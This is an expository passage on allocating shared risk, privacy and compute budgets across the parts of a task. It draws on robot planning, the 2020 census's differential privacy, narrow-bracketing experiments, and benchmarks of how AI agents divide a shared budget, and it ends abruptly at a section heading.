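A principal who limits the risk of a whole task also has a total to divide among its steps. But risks are harder to add up than pounds or hours, and each step's risk can look negligible by itself. If a task has 100 independent steps and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one fails is therefore about 63%, even though each step is 99% reliable.

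### A limit that holds however the parts are related

Few real steps are independent. If one hidden fault causes all the failures, so that the 100 steps fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure is only 1%. If no two steps ever fail together, it is 100%. The *union bound*, or Boole's inequality, covers every case:

P(at least one part fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The sum counts every outcome in which something fails, and it counts an outcome with three failures three times, so it can be too high but never too low. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applies the bound to chains of decisions by AI agents and notes that the bound does not assume independence.

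The bound lets the principal set a *risk budget*, a ceiling on the total chance of failure that is divided among the parts of the task. If the shares add up to no more than the ceiling, the whole task's chance of failure stays within it. Split equally over 100 steps, a 4% ceiling allows 0.04% per step. If the steps were independent, each could have 0.0408%, so the bound is only slightly stricter than necessary in that case.

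### Why equal shares are wasteful

Dividing risk equally is the obvious choice when little is known about the individual parts. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the risks of AI systems, divides a permitted failure probability δ equally among three components of risk and T future steps, so each component gets δ/(3T) at each step. If δ is 3% and there are 100 steps, each share is 0.01%. According to the paper, this rule is easy to implement but not necessarily efficient.

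Suppose the hospital will accept a 4% chance that a fault forces it to withdraw the dosing software. Lowering a part's risk to r costs k/r, where k is 1 for the dose calculation and 9 for the import of patient records, which are harder to get right. Equal shares of 2% cost

1/0.02 + 9/0.02 = 50 + 450 = 500.

At these shares, removing a little more risk costs nine times as much in the records as in the dose calculation. The hospital should therefore tolerate more risk in the records and less in the dose calculation until the marginal costs, k/r², are equal. This happens when the shares are proportional to √k, which gives 1% for the dose calculation and 3% for the records:

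1/0.01 + 9/0.03 = 100 + 300 = 400.

The total risk is the same and the hospital saves a fifth of the cost. With this kind of cost, splitting the risk equally between two parts never costs more than twice the minimum, but splitting it equally among many parts can cost much more than that. If 99 steps have a k of 1 and one step has a k of 10,000, equal shares cost more than 25 times the minimum.

As with the hours for safety testing, an overseer who saw only the records could not tell that 3% is the right share. The 3% figure also depends on treating the two failures as equally bad. If a wrong dose could kill someone and a faulty import would only cause delay, the hospital should multiply each probability by the harm that failure would do before adding them.

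### Iterative risk allocation

Formulas as simple as k/r are rare. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) describes how a robot can improve how it divides risk among steps without such a formula. The paper starts with the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall during the whole race below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow safety margin at the corners and a wide one elsewhere.

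Their test case was an unmanned submarine that maps the floor of Monterey Bay. It sees more detail when it travels lower, but currents can push it into the bottom. The plan covered 20 time steps, with a 5% limit on the chance of a crash at any point. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every time step an equal share of the risk, here 0.25%.
2. Convert each share into a safety margin above the seafloor, and find the lowest path that respects all the margins. Once the margins are fixed, this is an ordinary planning problem without probabilities.
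3. Find the steps at which the path stays clear of its margin. The actual risk there is smaller than the share.
4. Take back part of the unused share. In the test, the new share was 30% of the old one plus 70% of the actual risk, so a step with a share of 0.25% and an actual risk of 0.05% would keep 0.11%.
5. Divide the recovered risk equally among the steps at which the path touches its margin, which lets the submarine go lower there.
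6. Plan again, and repeat until the path stops improving.

No round can make the plan worse, because the old path is still allowed. The fourth step leaves every share at least as large as the risk the path takes, and the fifth step only loosens limits. But the algorithm may stop before it reaches the best plan. It moves risk from steps of the plan where a little more has no value to steps where it has some, without comparing how much each of the receiving steps would gain. Once the path touches every margin, the algorithm has no risk left to move, even if extra risk would improve the plan much more at some steps than at others.

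Ono and Williams compared it with two earlier methods:

| Method | Average altitude (m) | Actual chance of a crash | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 99.3 | below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Particle Control | 51.1 | 8.5% | 481.2 s |

Ellipsoidal relaxation uses a very cautious bound and spreads the risk evenly, so the submarine stayed nearly twice as high as it needed to. Particle Control plans against a random sample of disturbances. Its plan took the submarine lowest, but only by breaking the 5% limit. Computing that plan took almost five times as long as the submarine would have taken to carry it out. The best permissible altitude is between 51.1 and 55.2, so iterative risk allocation came within 10% of it.

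Better shares explain only part of the improvement from 99.3 to 55.2, because the older method's bound is also loose in other ways. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) makes a fairer comparison because it tests equal and iterated shares of the same 3% total. With equal shares, the true risk was far below 3%, so the plan was more cautious than required. Iterated shares brought the true risk very close to 3%.

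Later in 2008, Ono and Williams tested the method on 237 randomly generated control problems in *Iterative Risk Allocation*. Its average cost was 0.091, compared with 0.350 for ellipsoidal relaxation and 0.096 for Particle Control. It took a third of a second to compute, while Particle Control took 212 seconds. They also proved that dividing the risk among steps is a convex problem when the system is linear, the disturbances follow a normal distribution, and the total risk is at most 50%. A slower search can then reach the true optimum, but their own algorithm is still not guaranteed to.

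### What later planners do

The 2008 algorithm must start from a plan that keeps every step within its share of the risk, and such a plan may be hard to find in a cluttered space. The robot planner in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) moves unused risk allowance to steps that exceed their limit to find a first acceptable path.

Williams and Ono (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement*, let several vehicles share one risk budget through a market that finds a common price by trial and error, a process economists call tâtonnement. A later planner by Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata, described in Tech Briefs, replaces the limit on total risk with a penalty for risk in the quantity it minimizes. Engineers had long penalized failure, but an arbitrary penalty does not guarantee any particular limit. This planner adjusts the penalty to fit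 the limit, much as the hospital adjusted its price per hour.

Different ways of dividing the same risk budget can also lead to different levels of actual risk. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) divides one total among four future steps in different ways. Equal shares led to violations 1.2% of the time on average. Larger shares for the early steps and smaller ones for the later steps reduced this to 0.25%, but the controller had to act more gently. The nominal total was far above the actual risk in both cases.

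*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) keeps a running risk budget for AI agents built on language models. Before each step, it estimates the risk of an unusually bad outcome and compares this with the remaining budget. The agent takes the step if it fits, stops afterward if the step uses up the budget exactly, and has to try a different action if the step would exceed the budget. Unlike a part-level check, this one uses the shared total. But it only tests whether the budget can cover the step, so an early action with little benefit can use up budget that a later one needed more.

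### Privacy loss

Statistical agencies face a similar problem with confidentiality, because tables that are harmless separately can reveal personal information when combined. Suppose one table gives 40 as the average age of the ten residents of a block, and another gives 38 as the average age of the nine who rent. An official who checked each table separately for identifiable people would approve both. But the ages add up to 400 and 342, so a reader with both tables can work out that the only homeowner is 58.

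A census publishes billions of figures. With enough of them, software can reconstruct individual records, which an attacker can match to commercial files that include names. The US Census Bureau's internal tests showed that such matching could re-identify more than 52 million people from the 2010 census, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

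*Differential privacy* deals with this by adding random noise to the published figures and measuring how much each release could reveal. Take any two data sets that differ in one person's record. A method of publication has a *privacy-loss parameter* of ε if, for every set E of possible results,

P(result in E, from the first data set) ≤ e^ε × P(result in E, from the second).

If ε is 0, the results do not depend on anyone's record and are useless as statistics. A larger ε allows less noise, so the results can be more accurate. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

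*Basic composition* is the rule for adding these losses. If several releases use independent noise and have losses of ε₁ to εₖ, their joint loss is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ. Because the noise is independent, the probability of a combination of results is the product of the separate probabilities. The ratio of this probability between the two data sets is therefore at most e^ε₁ × … × e^εₖ, or e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ). A loss of 0.1 is a strong guarantee for one table, but a hundred such tables have a total loss of up to 10. That allows a ratio of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee for the set.

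This rule holds whatever else an attacker knows and however cleverly the attacker combines the tables. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains that older methods have no equivalent. For example, withholding a figure protects people only against an attacker who knows nothing relevant beyond what the agency published.

### How the Census Bureau divided its total

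The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census tables that states need to redraw voting districts. According to the Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, which consists solely of senior career executives, decided how much total privacy loss to allow and how to divide it. Abowd and colleagues report that the committee generally asked for the smallest total that met given standards of accuracy, whereas in theory such a committee sets the total first and asks for the most accurate tables it allows.

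The main standard came from voting rights law. In areas with at least 500 people, the published percentage for the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five points of the counted percentage at least 95% of the time. When the team looked for the smallest total that achieved this kind of accuracy, statistics for counties and tracts (areas between a county and a neighbourhood in size) got worse. Experts on those statistics then set their own targets.

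The conflict was hard to avoid because people who draw districts need accurate figures for the smallest areas and detailed figures on race, while the bureau's annual population estimates need accuracy for larger areas and detail on age more than on race. Abowd and colleagues found "very little guidance" in earlier work on how to divide a privacy budget among such uses, so the bureau worked by trial and error. By April 2021 it had made more than 600 experimental runs, as it reported in *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget* (2021).

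The April version divided the budget for the tables about people like this:

| Geographic level | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Nation | 5% |
| States | 15% |
| Counties | 8% |
| Tracts | 5% |
| Block groups | 17% |
| Blocks | 51% |

Within each level, the bureau divided the share again among groups of questions, such as race or voting age. In the tables about housing, block groups received 88%. (The bureau kept its accounts in a related measure, ρ, which also adds up, and converted the results to ε for the public.)

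The total grew as users responded. The first four test releases used an ε of 4.0 for the tables about people, though the Census Bureau had always expected the final figure to be higher. The April release used 10.3. In June the Census Bureau (2021) announced 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, a total of 19.61.

Users had complained that the April figures were less accurate for tribal areas, that errors differed between large and small places and between diverse and homogeneous ones, and that the tables on race, towns and housing occupancy were not accurate enough. The bureau addressed some complaints by changing how it grouped areas and processed the noisy figures, which did not weaken privacy, and others by using more of the privacy budget. It refused requests for nearly perfect accuracy in individual blocks because that would have made the protection pointless.

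Each request for more accuracy may have been reasonable, but together they helped raise the total so high that the formal guarantee means little. With an ε of 19.61, one person's record could, in the worst case, change the probability of some result by a factor of more than 300 million, though a real attacker might learn very little. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that it is hard to know how much protection such high values actually provide. An agency can add up its privacy losses correctly and still have no good way to decide how large the total should be.

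The sum also left out the exact figures the bureau published for each state's population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and nursing homes. Under the theory, an exact figure has an infinite privacy loss, so counting these would have made any budget meaningless. Abowd and colleagues state that their accounts ignore these figures.

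The dispute over accuracy continued after the release. Alabama had sued to block the new method, but the case was dropped, and states across the country drew their districts from the noisy figures. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to any new statistics. The bureau must instead publish less detailed figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust.

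John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, replied in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that the new rule is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". The public may find rounded figures easier to trust than deliberately altered ones, but the ban also removes the only method with a proven rule for adding up how much information many tables reveal together.

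### When failures have a common cause

The submarine's actual risk was 3.7%, although its shares added up to 5%. Much of the difference probably comes from overlap. A vehicle that is too low at one moment tends to be too low five seconds later, and the union bound counts both failures. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) also finds the bound loose in problems where the same random disturbance affects every constraint.

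Correcting for the overlap is easy with two parts. If each fails 10% of the time and the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both fail together 5.5% of the time, so the chance of at least one failure is 10% + 10% − 5.5% = 14.5%. With more parts, subtracting the overlap of every pair can give far too low a figure. If three parts each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, their failure rates add up to 30% and so do the three overlaps, which gives a risk of zero when the true risk is 10%.

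In all these cases one failure is enough to spoil the whole, and a common cause makes the total risk smaller than the sum. When the parts are backups for one another, a common cause makes the total risk larger than if they failed independently. Suppose five studies agree that the dosing software is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five are misleading is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they share a flaw, such as the same faulty patient records, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

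Even a small chance of a shared flaw matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the records are faulty in a way that misleads every study, and that otherwise the studies go wrong independently, at a rate that keeps each one's total risk at 10%. All five are then misleading about once in 100 times, which is a thousand times as often as under independence. Doing without the fifth study would raise this risk only from 1.001% to 1.007%, whereas halving the chance of faulty records would cut it to about 0.5%. The hospital should therefore pay someone to check the records before it pays for more studies of the same kind. Reviewing the studies one at a time would not suggest this, because each is as reliable as it would be if the others did not exist. (The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has made a similar argument about evidence that AI systems are safe.)

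### Which risks a ledger can add

Whether an overseer can keep a running total of risk depends on the quantity recorded for each part:

| Quantity recorded for each part | What the sum gives |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | The exact total, however the parts are related |
| Chance of failure, where one failure spoils the whole | An upper limit |
| Privacy loss ε, with independent noise in each release | An upper limit |
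| Chance that a backup fails, where all must fail | Nothing useful; the chance that all fail is at most the smallest entry |
| Loss that will be exceeded at most 5% of the time | Possibly far too low a figure |

Expected losses are the easiest to add, but they conceal how the losses are spread. A hundred steps that each have a 1% chance of losing $1,000 have an expected loss of $1,000, whether they fail separately or all at once. In the second case there is a 1% chance of losing $100,000, which a small clinic might not survive. (People who face several gambles often judge them one at a time and miss such differences.)

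The last row of the table is the most likely to mislead people, because banks and insurers often express risk in that form. Suppose two parts of a task each have a 4% chance of losing $1 million. The loss exceeded at most 5% of the time is zero for each part, so adding the two figures gives zero. But if the parts are independent, the chance of losing at least $1 million is 7.8%, so the correct figure for the whole task is $1 million.

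Even when a quantity can be added up across steps, the total is accurate only if each step's figure reflects the conditions in which that step will run. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in an AI agent's work can lead to serious actions later. Suppose that 20% of the time, an agent's first step leaves a flaw too small for its check to catch. The second step fails 1% of the time with clean input and 11% of the time with flawed input. Its true failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11%, or 3%, but a team that tested it only on clean input would record 1%. More tests on clean input would make the team more confident in that figure without correcting it.

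## Deciding one piece at a time: experiments on narrow bracketing

A person who can see every part of a task may still decide about each part separately. *Narrow bracketing* means making each of several connected choices as if it were the only one, and *broad bracketing* means looking for the best combination. The bad allocations described so far mostly came from people who knew too little about the other parts. The people in these experiments had all the facts, and many still chose a combination that was worse, by anyone's standards, than another they could have chosen.

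### Two decisions on one page

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine facing two decisions at once and to read both before answering:

- Decision 1: A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
- Decision 2: C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

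About 85% chose A, 87% chose D and 73% chose both, according to Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*. Neither choice looks foolish by itself. B pays $250 on average, so choosing A costs only $10 and removes the risk. C and D both lose $750 on average, and D offers some hope of losing nothing. If the gambles are independent, the four combinations look like this:

| Combination | Possible results | Average |
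|---|---|---|
| A and C | −$510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25%: +$240; 75%: −$760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25%: +$250; 75%: −$750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25%: +$1,000; 37.5%: $0; 56.25%: −$1,000 | −$500 |

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D together, but with $10 more in each outcome. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose B and C, whatever their attitude to risk. Economists say that the better combination *dominates* the other. When Tversky and Kahneman offered people the two combinations with the amounts already added up, everyone chose B and C.

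People lose the $10 because they treat the same risk differently in the two decisions. Gamble B is gamble D with $1,000 added to both outcomes. Someone who chooses A and D gives up $10 to avoid this risk in the first decision, then accepts it without compensation in the second. Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory* predicts this pattern because it assumes that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

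### The theorem and its exception

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) proved that even among people with steadier attitudes to risk, hardly any can safely decide one thing at a time.

The theorem uses the *risk premium*, the amount of average winnings a person would give up to swap a gamble for a sure payment. If adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium, then there is a pair of independent choices, each between a gamble and a sure payment, in which that person picks a dominated combination. The loss can be arbitrarily close to the change in the premium.

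To prove it, let L be a gamble with average m and premium π, and let L + s be the same gamble with s added to every outcome and a larger premium π′. (If the premium falls instead, swap the roles of the two gambles.) Offer the person these choices, where ε is tiny:

1. L + s, or a sure payment of m + s − π′ + ε.
2. L, or a sure payment of m − π − ε.

The person slightly prefers the sure payment in the first choice and the gamble in the second, and so ends up with L + m + s − π′ + ε. The opposite choices would have given L + s + m − π − ε, which is the same risk with π′ − π − 2ε more money. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, L is gamble D and s is $1,000. Choosing A implies a premium of at least $10 for B, and choosing D implies a premium of zero or less.

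A person who never seeks risk can make the same mistake. Suppose someone values x dollars at √x and applies this to each choice separately. An even chance of $0 or $100 is then worth a sure $25, and an even chance of $300 or $400 is worth about $348.20. This person would take a sure $26 over the smaller gamble but choose the larger gamble over a sure $348, and end up with $326 or $426. The opposite choices would have given $348 or $448.

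The exception is *constant absolute risk aversion*, which means that adding a fixed sum to every outcome doesn't change the risk premium. Among people who maximise expected utility, it covers those whose utility function is −e^(−rx) or its risk-seeking counterpart, and those who care only about the average outcome. Such a person would pay the same amount to avoid a $100 bet whether they had $1,000 or $1 million in the bank. Most economists think other preferences fit people better. If the gambles may be correlated and the person ignores the correlations, only indifference to risk is safe.

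Even a slight tendency to bracket narrowly is enough to cause the error in some pair of choices, though the theorem does not give the size of the loss. Rabin and Weizsäcker calculate that a full narrow bracketer with typical preferences, as estimated from a survey, could lose $183 on one pair in which no single amount exceeds $2,500. They did not study how often such pairs arise in ordinary life, but a single bad pair among many decisions makes the whole combination worse than it needed to be.

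### Larger brackets

People can also consider some choices together and others separately. In *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, Ke and Zhang (2026) study someone who sorts sources of income into groups, finds the sure amount that each group's total is worth, and adds up those amounts. If salary and investments form one group and rental income another, this person never chooses a dominated combination when only salary and investments are at stake, but may do so when rental income is too. Merging groups makes this error harder to commit, but in general only merging all of them rules it out.

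When the sources are independent, constant absolute risk aversion again makes the grouping harmless, but only if it is equally strong in every group. This matters when different people manage different groups. Suppose one manager gives up $50 of average income to avoid a gamble, while another takes on an identical gamble for an extra $10. Each manager is consistent, but their organisation could have had the same risk and $40 more average income.

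### How many people do it

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the original experiment at University College London, mostly with students, using sums of £2.40, £7.50 and £10. To make the losses feel real, they told participants a day in advance that they would get £22 for turning up. With real money, 28% of 53 participants chose A and D. With imaginary payments of the same size, 34% did, which is not a significant difference. The share was 54% when the imaginary payments were a hundred times larger. Another 45 participants chose, for real money, among the four combinations with the results already added up, and none of them chose A and D.

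A survey of a representative sample of Americans, with imaginary payments, included the original problem and three new ones:

| Problem | Average loss from the dominated combination | Chose it when the decisions were separate | Chose it when the combinations were shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| 2 | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | $50 | 50% | not tested |
| 4 | $75 | 40% | 3% |

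The 29% is odd because these respondents saw the totals, so narrow bracketing cannot explain their choice. In that problem, the dominated combination gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, and the better one gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation, but suggest that people may like having fewer numbers to consider, or that a $1,000 loss may look worse next to a small gain. A preference for simplicity does not explain the original result, because the two combinations there are about equally complex, as *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) points out.

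The share who choose A and D does not measure how many people bracket narrowly, because a narrow bracketer who enjoys gambling would choose B and D, which no other combination dominates. Rabin and Weizsäcker therefore fitted the survey data with a statistical model in which everyone has the same attitude to risk, but some people combine their choices and others do not. They estimated that 89% bracket narrowly, compared with 83% in the working-paper version (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2007).

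Another comparison avoids the clearly false assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk. Two groups of respondents faced the same sixteen combinations, but different decisions were presented jointly to each group. Broad bracketers could account for at most a third of the answers, however much their tastes differed. People with more education or better mathematical skills did not bracket significantly more broadly.

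### Evidence against one theory, or for another?

Ellis and Freeman argue that this kind of experiment can show that people fail to bracket broadly but cannot test whether they bracket narrowly. Someone who chooses A and D has not combined the decisions properly, but may have combined them partly or made some other mistake.

Ellis and Freeman's own experiments could show that people do not bracket narrowly. Participants divided budgets between two or more things, and the same budget appeared in several tasks, each time alongside different budgets. A narrow bracketer ignores the other budgets, so their choices must be consistent with one set of preferences applied to each budget separately. A broad bracketer's totals must be consistent with one set of preferences applied to everything that was affordable overall. The experiments covered investments, gifts to other people, and shopping for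 fictitious goods. Ellis and Freeman set the value of these goods to participants, so tastes could not explain the shopping results.

In the three experiments, 40% to 43% of participants passed only the test for narrow bracketing, and 0% to 15% passed only the test for broad bracketing. About half failed both. Ellis and Freeman also assigned each person to the theory that best predicted their choices, adjusting for how much each theory permits. They classified 73% as narrow bracketers, 14% as broad and 5% as something in between, though many of the 73% did not follow narrow bracketing exactly.

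People behave similarly when they divide effort. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) paid online workers to decode sequences of letters. One group chose between decoding 15 sequences for $6 and 30 for a larger total. Another group had to decode 15 sequences for $2, and chose between doing no more for an extra $4 and doing 15 more for a larger extra sum. Both groups faced the same possible workloads and earnings.

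In one version, workers who saw the totals wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 sequences, while those who saw only the extras wanted $2.07. A third group, which saw the same extras but had no required work, wanted $2.31. If decoding becomes more tiresome as it goes on, and the second group had taken its 15 required sequences into account, it should have asked for more than the third group. It asked for slightly less, though the difference was only weakly significant.

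Fallucchi and Kaufmann also proved that narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices only if the worth of a total is the sum of the worths of its pieces. This condition is even stricter than separability between parts because it also applies within a part, so the thirtieth hour of polish would have to be worth as much as the first.

### Reasons to decide separately

Thirty yes-or-no decisions have more than a billion possible combinations, so considering every combination soon becomes impossible. Ellis and Freeman cite work by Kőszegi and Matějka that explains separate mental budgets as a response to the effort of paying attention, and work by Galperti that explains them as a form of self-control. Someone who tends to overspend in the moment may do better with a fixed limit for each category, even if the limit sometimes prevents a sensible transfer. For the same reason, a hospital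 might cap the hours its agent can spend on polish if it knows the agent tends to keep polishing.

These reasons do not explain every case. The workers who decoded letters only had to notice that 15 + 15 = 30 and add two sums of money, so Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that the workers' behaviour was a mistake rather than an efficient way to save mental effort. The mistake may still come from a habit that usually helps people.

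Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider the defence that people feel gains and losses when they hear about them. Someone who will learn the results of two investments in different years might reasonably care about each result separately. The gambles in their experiments were settled at the same time, so this defence does not excuse choosing A and D.

### Language models

There is little direct evidence on whether language models bracket narrowly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen questions from psychology. One question, adapted from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, tests *narrow framing*, a closely related bias. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the typical human answer in all 100 attempts, and GPT-4 did so in 81. Claude 3 Opus always gave an answer that was neither typically human nor rational.

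The prompt told the models to treat each scenario as completely separate, so this did not test combined choices. The models are also several generations old. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) contrasts the risky choices of reasoning models with those of conversational ones, so GPT-4 and its contemporaries may be a poor guide to current systems. However, more advanced models may still show the bias. In Bini and colleagues' study, they gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, and telling models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by only about four percentage points.

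Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem implies that a model that decides piece by piece can end up with a dominated combination of choices if its risk aversion varies. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) estimated risk aversion from the contracts that models accepted or declined at different levels of wealth. For most models, it was roughly constant when wealth was at least −2 in the experiment's units, and lower when wealth was below −2. If these models bracket narrowly, they are close to the theorem's exception for constant risk aversion in the upper range, but a pair of choices that spans both ranges could lead them to a dominated combination.

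Newer models are inconsistent in a related way. In an example from *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* (2026), a small business has one sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. Asked which to call first, the model recommends the safer lead, but in a separate session it puts a higher price on the riskier one. The pattern held across 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Either answer might be sensible, but a business that followed both would accept less money for the lead it prefers than for the other one.

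The contract experiment comes closest to a test of narrow bracketing because the models' profits added up, but the contracts came one after another. A direct test would present two decisions at once, as Tversky and Kahneman did. It would be easy to run, but it should use new figures because the models have probably seen the original ones in training. The tester can construct new figures using the method in the theorem's proof. The tester finds the sure amount that a model treats as equal in value to a gamble, does the same after adding a fixed sum to the gamble's outcomes, and builds the two choices from these amounts.

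### From choosing to reviewing

Participants in these experiments make the choices themselves, whereas an overseer usually approves or rejects what someone else has chosen. If one reviewer sees only the first decision and another sees only the second, their psychology hardly matters. A and D are each defensible on their own, so two perfectly careful reviewers could approve a dominated combination.

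It is harder to predict what a single reviewer would do with both decisions on the same page. The London students saw both decisions together, with their own money at stake, and over a quarter of them chose the dominated combination. A reviewer might do better because the hope of avoiding a loss is less tempting when the loss is someone else's. But requests for approval often leave out the options that the chooser rejected, and a reviewer who can't compare A and D with B and C might do worse.

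The 28% and 66% therefore don't estimate how often reviewers would miss a bad combination. To measure that, an experimenter could tell reviewers that a colleague had chosen A and D, show all four options to some and only the chosen two to others, and count how many in each group approve. Showing half of each group the combined outcomes would test whether this presentation, which helped choosers, also helps reviewers.

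## How AI agents divide a shared budget

When the parts of a task share a budget, an AI agent faces the same difficulty as the people in the bracketing experiments. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well agents handle this. Most tests give each task its own allowance and, as *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) observes, report what the agent used only afterwards. An agent can therefore use its full allowance on each task without leaving less for the others.

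### Six problems under one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement so far of how models divide a shared budget. Models were given contests of six problems, with a single budget for each contest. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one in random order, and the models were not told which was which. A correct answer earned one point regardless of the problem's difficulty. There were 50 contests in each of three subjects: olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning.

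Wang and colleagues tested each model with and without tools. The budget was a number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes) when the model had no tools, and a number of actions, such as running a program, when it did. Thinking and writing down answers did not count toward the limit on actions. They first let each model work without a limit, then set its budget at either 20% (tight) or 80% (loose) of what it had used.

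To find out what a better division could achieve, they also had each model attempt every problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels. This gave a success rate q for each problem at each level. A computer then chose a level for each problem, or left it out, so as to

maximise q₁(b₁) + … + q₆(b₆), subject to b₁ + … + b₆ ≤ B,

where B is the contest's budget. This is the hospital's allocation problem again, except that the values come from measurements. Six options for each of six problems make only 46,656 combinations, so the computer could try them all.

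Six models took part in the main comparison: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, Hy-3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With three subjects, two budgets, and tools or no tools, this makes 72 comparisons. The computed allocation at least matched the model's own in all 72 and beat it in 71. The gaps varied enormously, as this selection shows:

| Model | Contest | Budget for six problems | Model's own score | Computed allocation |
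|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mathematics, tools | 1 action | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Mathematics, tools | 10 actions | 4.96 | 5.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Programming, no tools | 4,216 tokens | 2.68 | 3.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Programming, tools | 7 actions | 2.60 | 4.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Abstract reasoning, no tools | 36 tokens | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| Hy-3 | Abstract reasoning, tools | 8 actions | 0.80 | 4.32 |

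Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 correct answers out of six. But some of the budgets were very strange. For example, GPT-5.5 had used so little text without a limit that its tight budget was about 27 words for six problems.

An equal split gives every problem the same share of the budget, whatever the problem, yet with a loose budget and no tools it beat some models' own allocations. Wang and colleagues count three such models in their abstract but name four in their results. However, the comparison favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 separate attempts solved it within a sixth of the budget, while the contest score is an average over attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and would then get full credit. A real equal split, with one attempt at each problem, would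 score lower, perhaps lower than the models' own allocations.

### Ten actions on one problem

In one programming contest, DeepSeek-Chat, another model in the study, had ten actions for six problems and started with Problem C. It used five actions writing and rewriting a program, three fixing errors in creating and compiling the file, one on a version that finally compiled, and the last on a sample test. The program was wrong, and the agent had not tried the other five problems, so it scored 0 out of 6. In separate runs, the same model had solved four of those five in two actions each, so eight actions could have produced four correct answers.

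Each action was a reasonable response to the error before it. Starting with Problem C was also reasonable, since it was one of the easy problems and the model had solved it in as few as three actions when given it alone. The agent's mistake was never considering what else it could do with the budget that another repair would use. An overseer would have seen six wrong or missing answers and could easily have concluded that the problems were too hard. Only the separate runs show that the model could solve four of them.

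Wang and colleagues chose this case for its clarity, but they also had ten people read all 18,000 contest records. For each problem that the computed allocation included and the model missed, a reader assigned a main cause. With tools and a tight budget, the largest cause for four of the six models was using the budget on other problems, which accounted for 42% of the misses for GLM-5.2 and up to 95% for Hy-3. With a loose budget, the largest cause for most models was abandoning a problem after partial progress. Only one person read each record, so it is unclear how often two readers would have agreed.

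The order of the problems gives evidence that does not depend on the computed allocation. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, under both budgets. With a tight budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the text, compared with an equal share of 17%. Because the order was random, the last problem was no harder or less valuable than the first, so having to leave something out does not by itself explain why models did worse on the last one.

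### How much of the gap is bad allocation?

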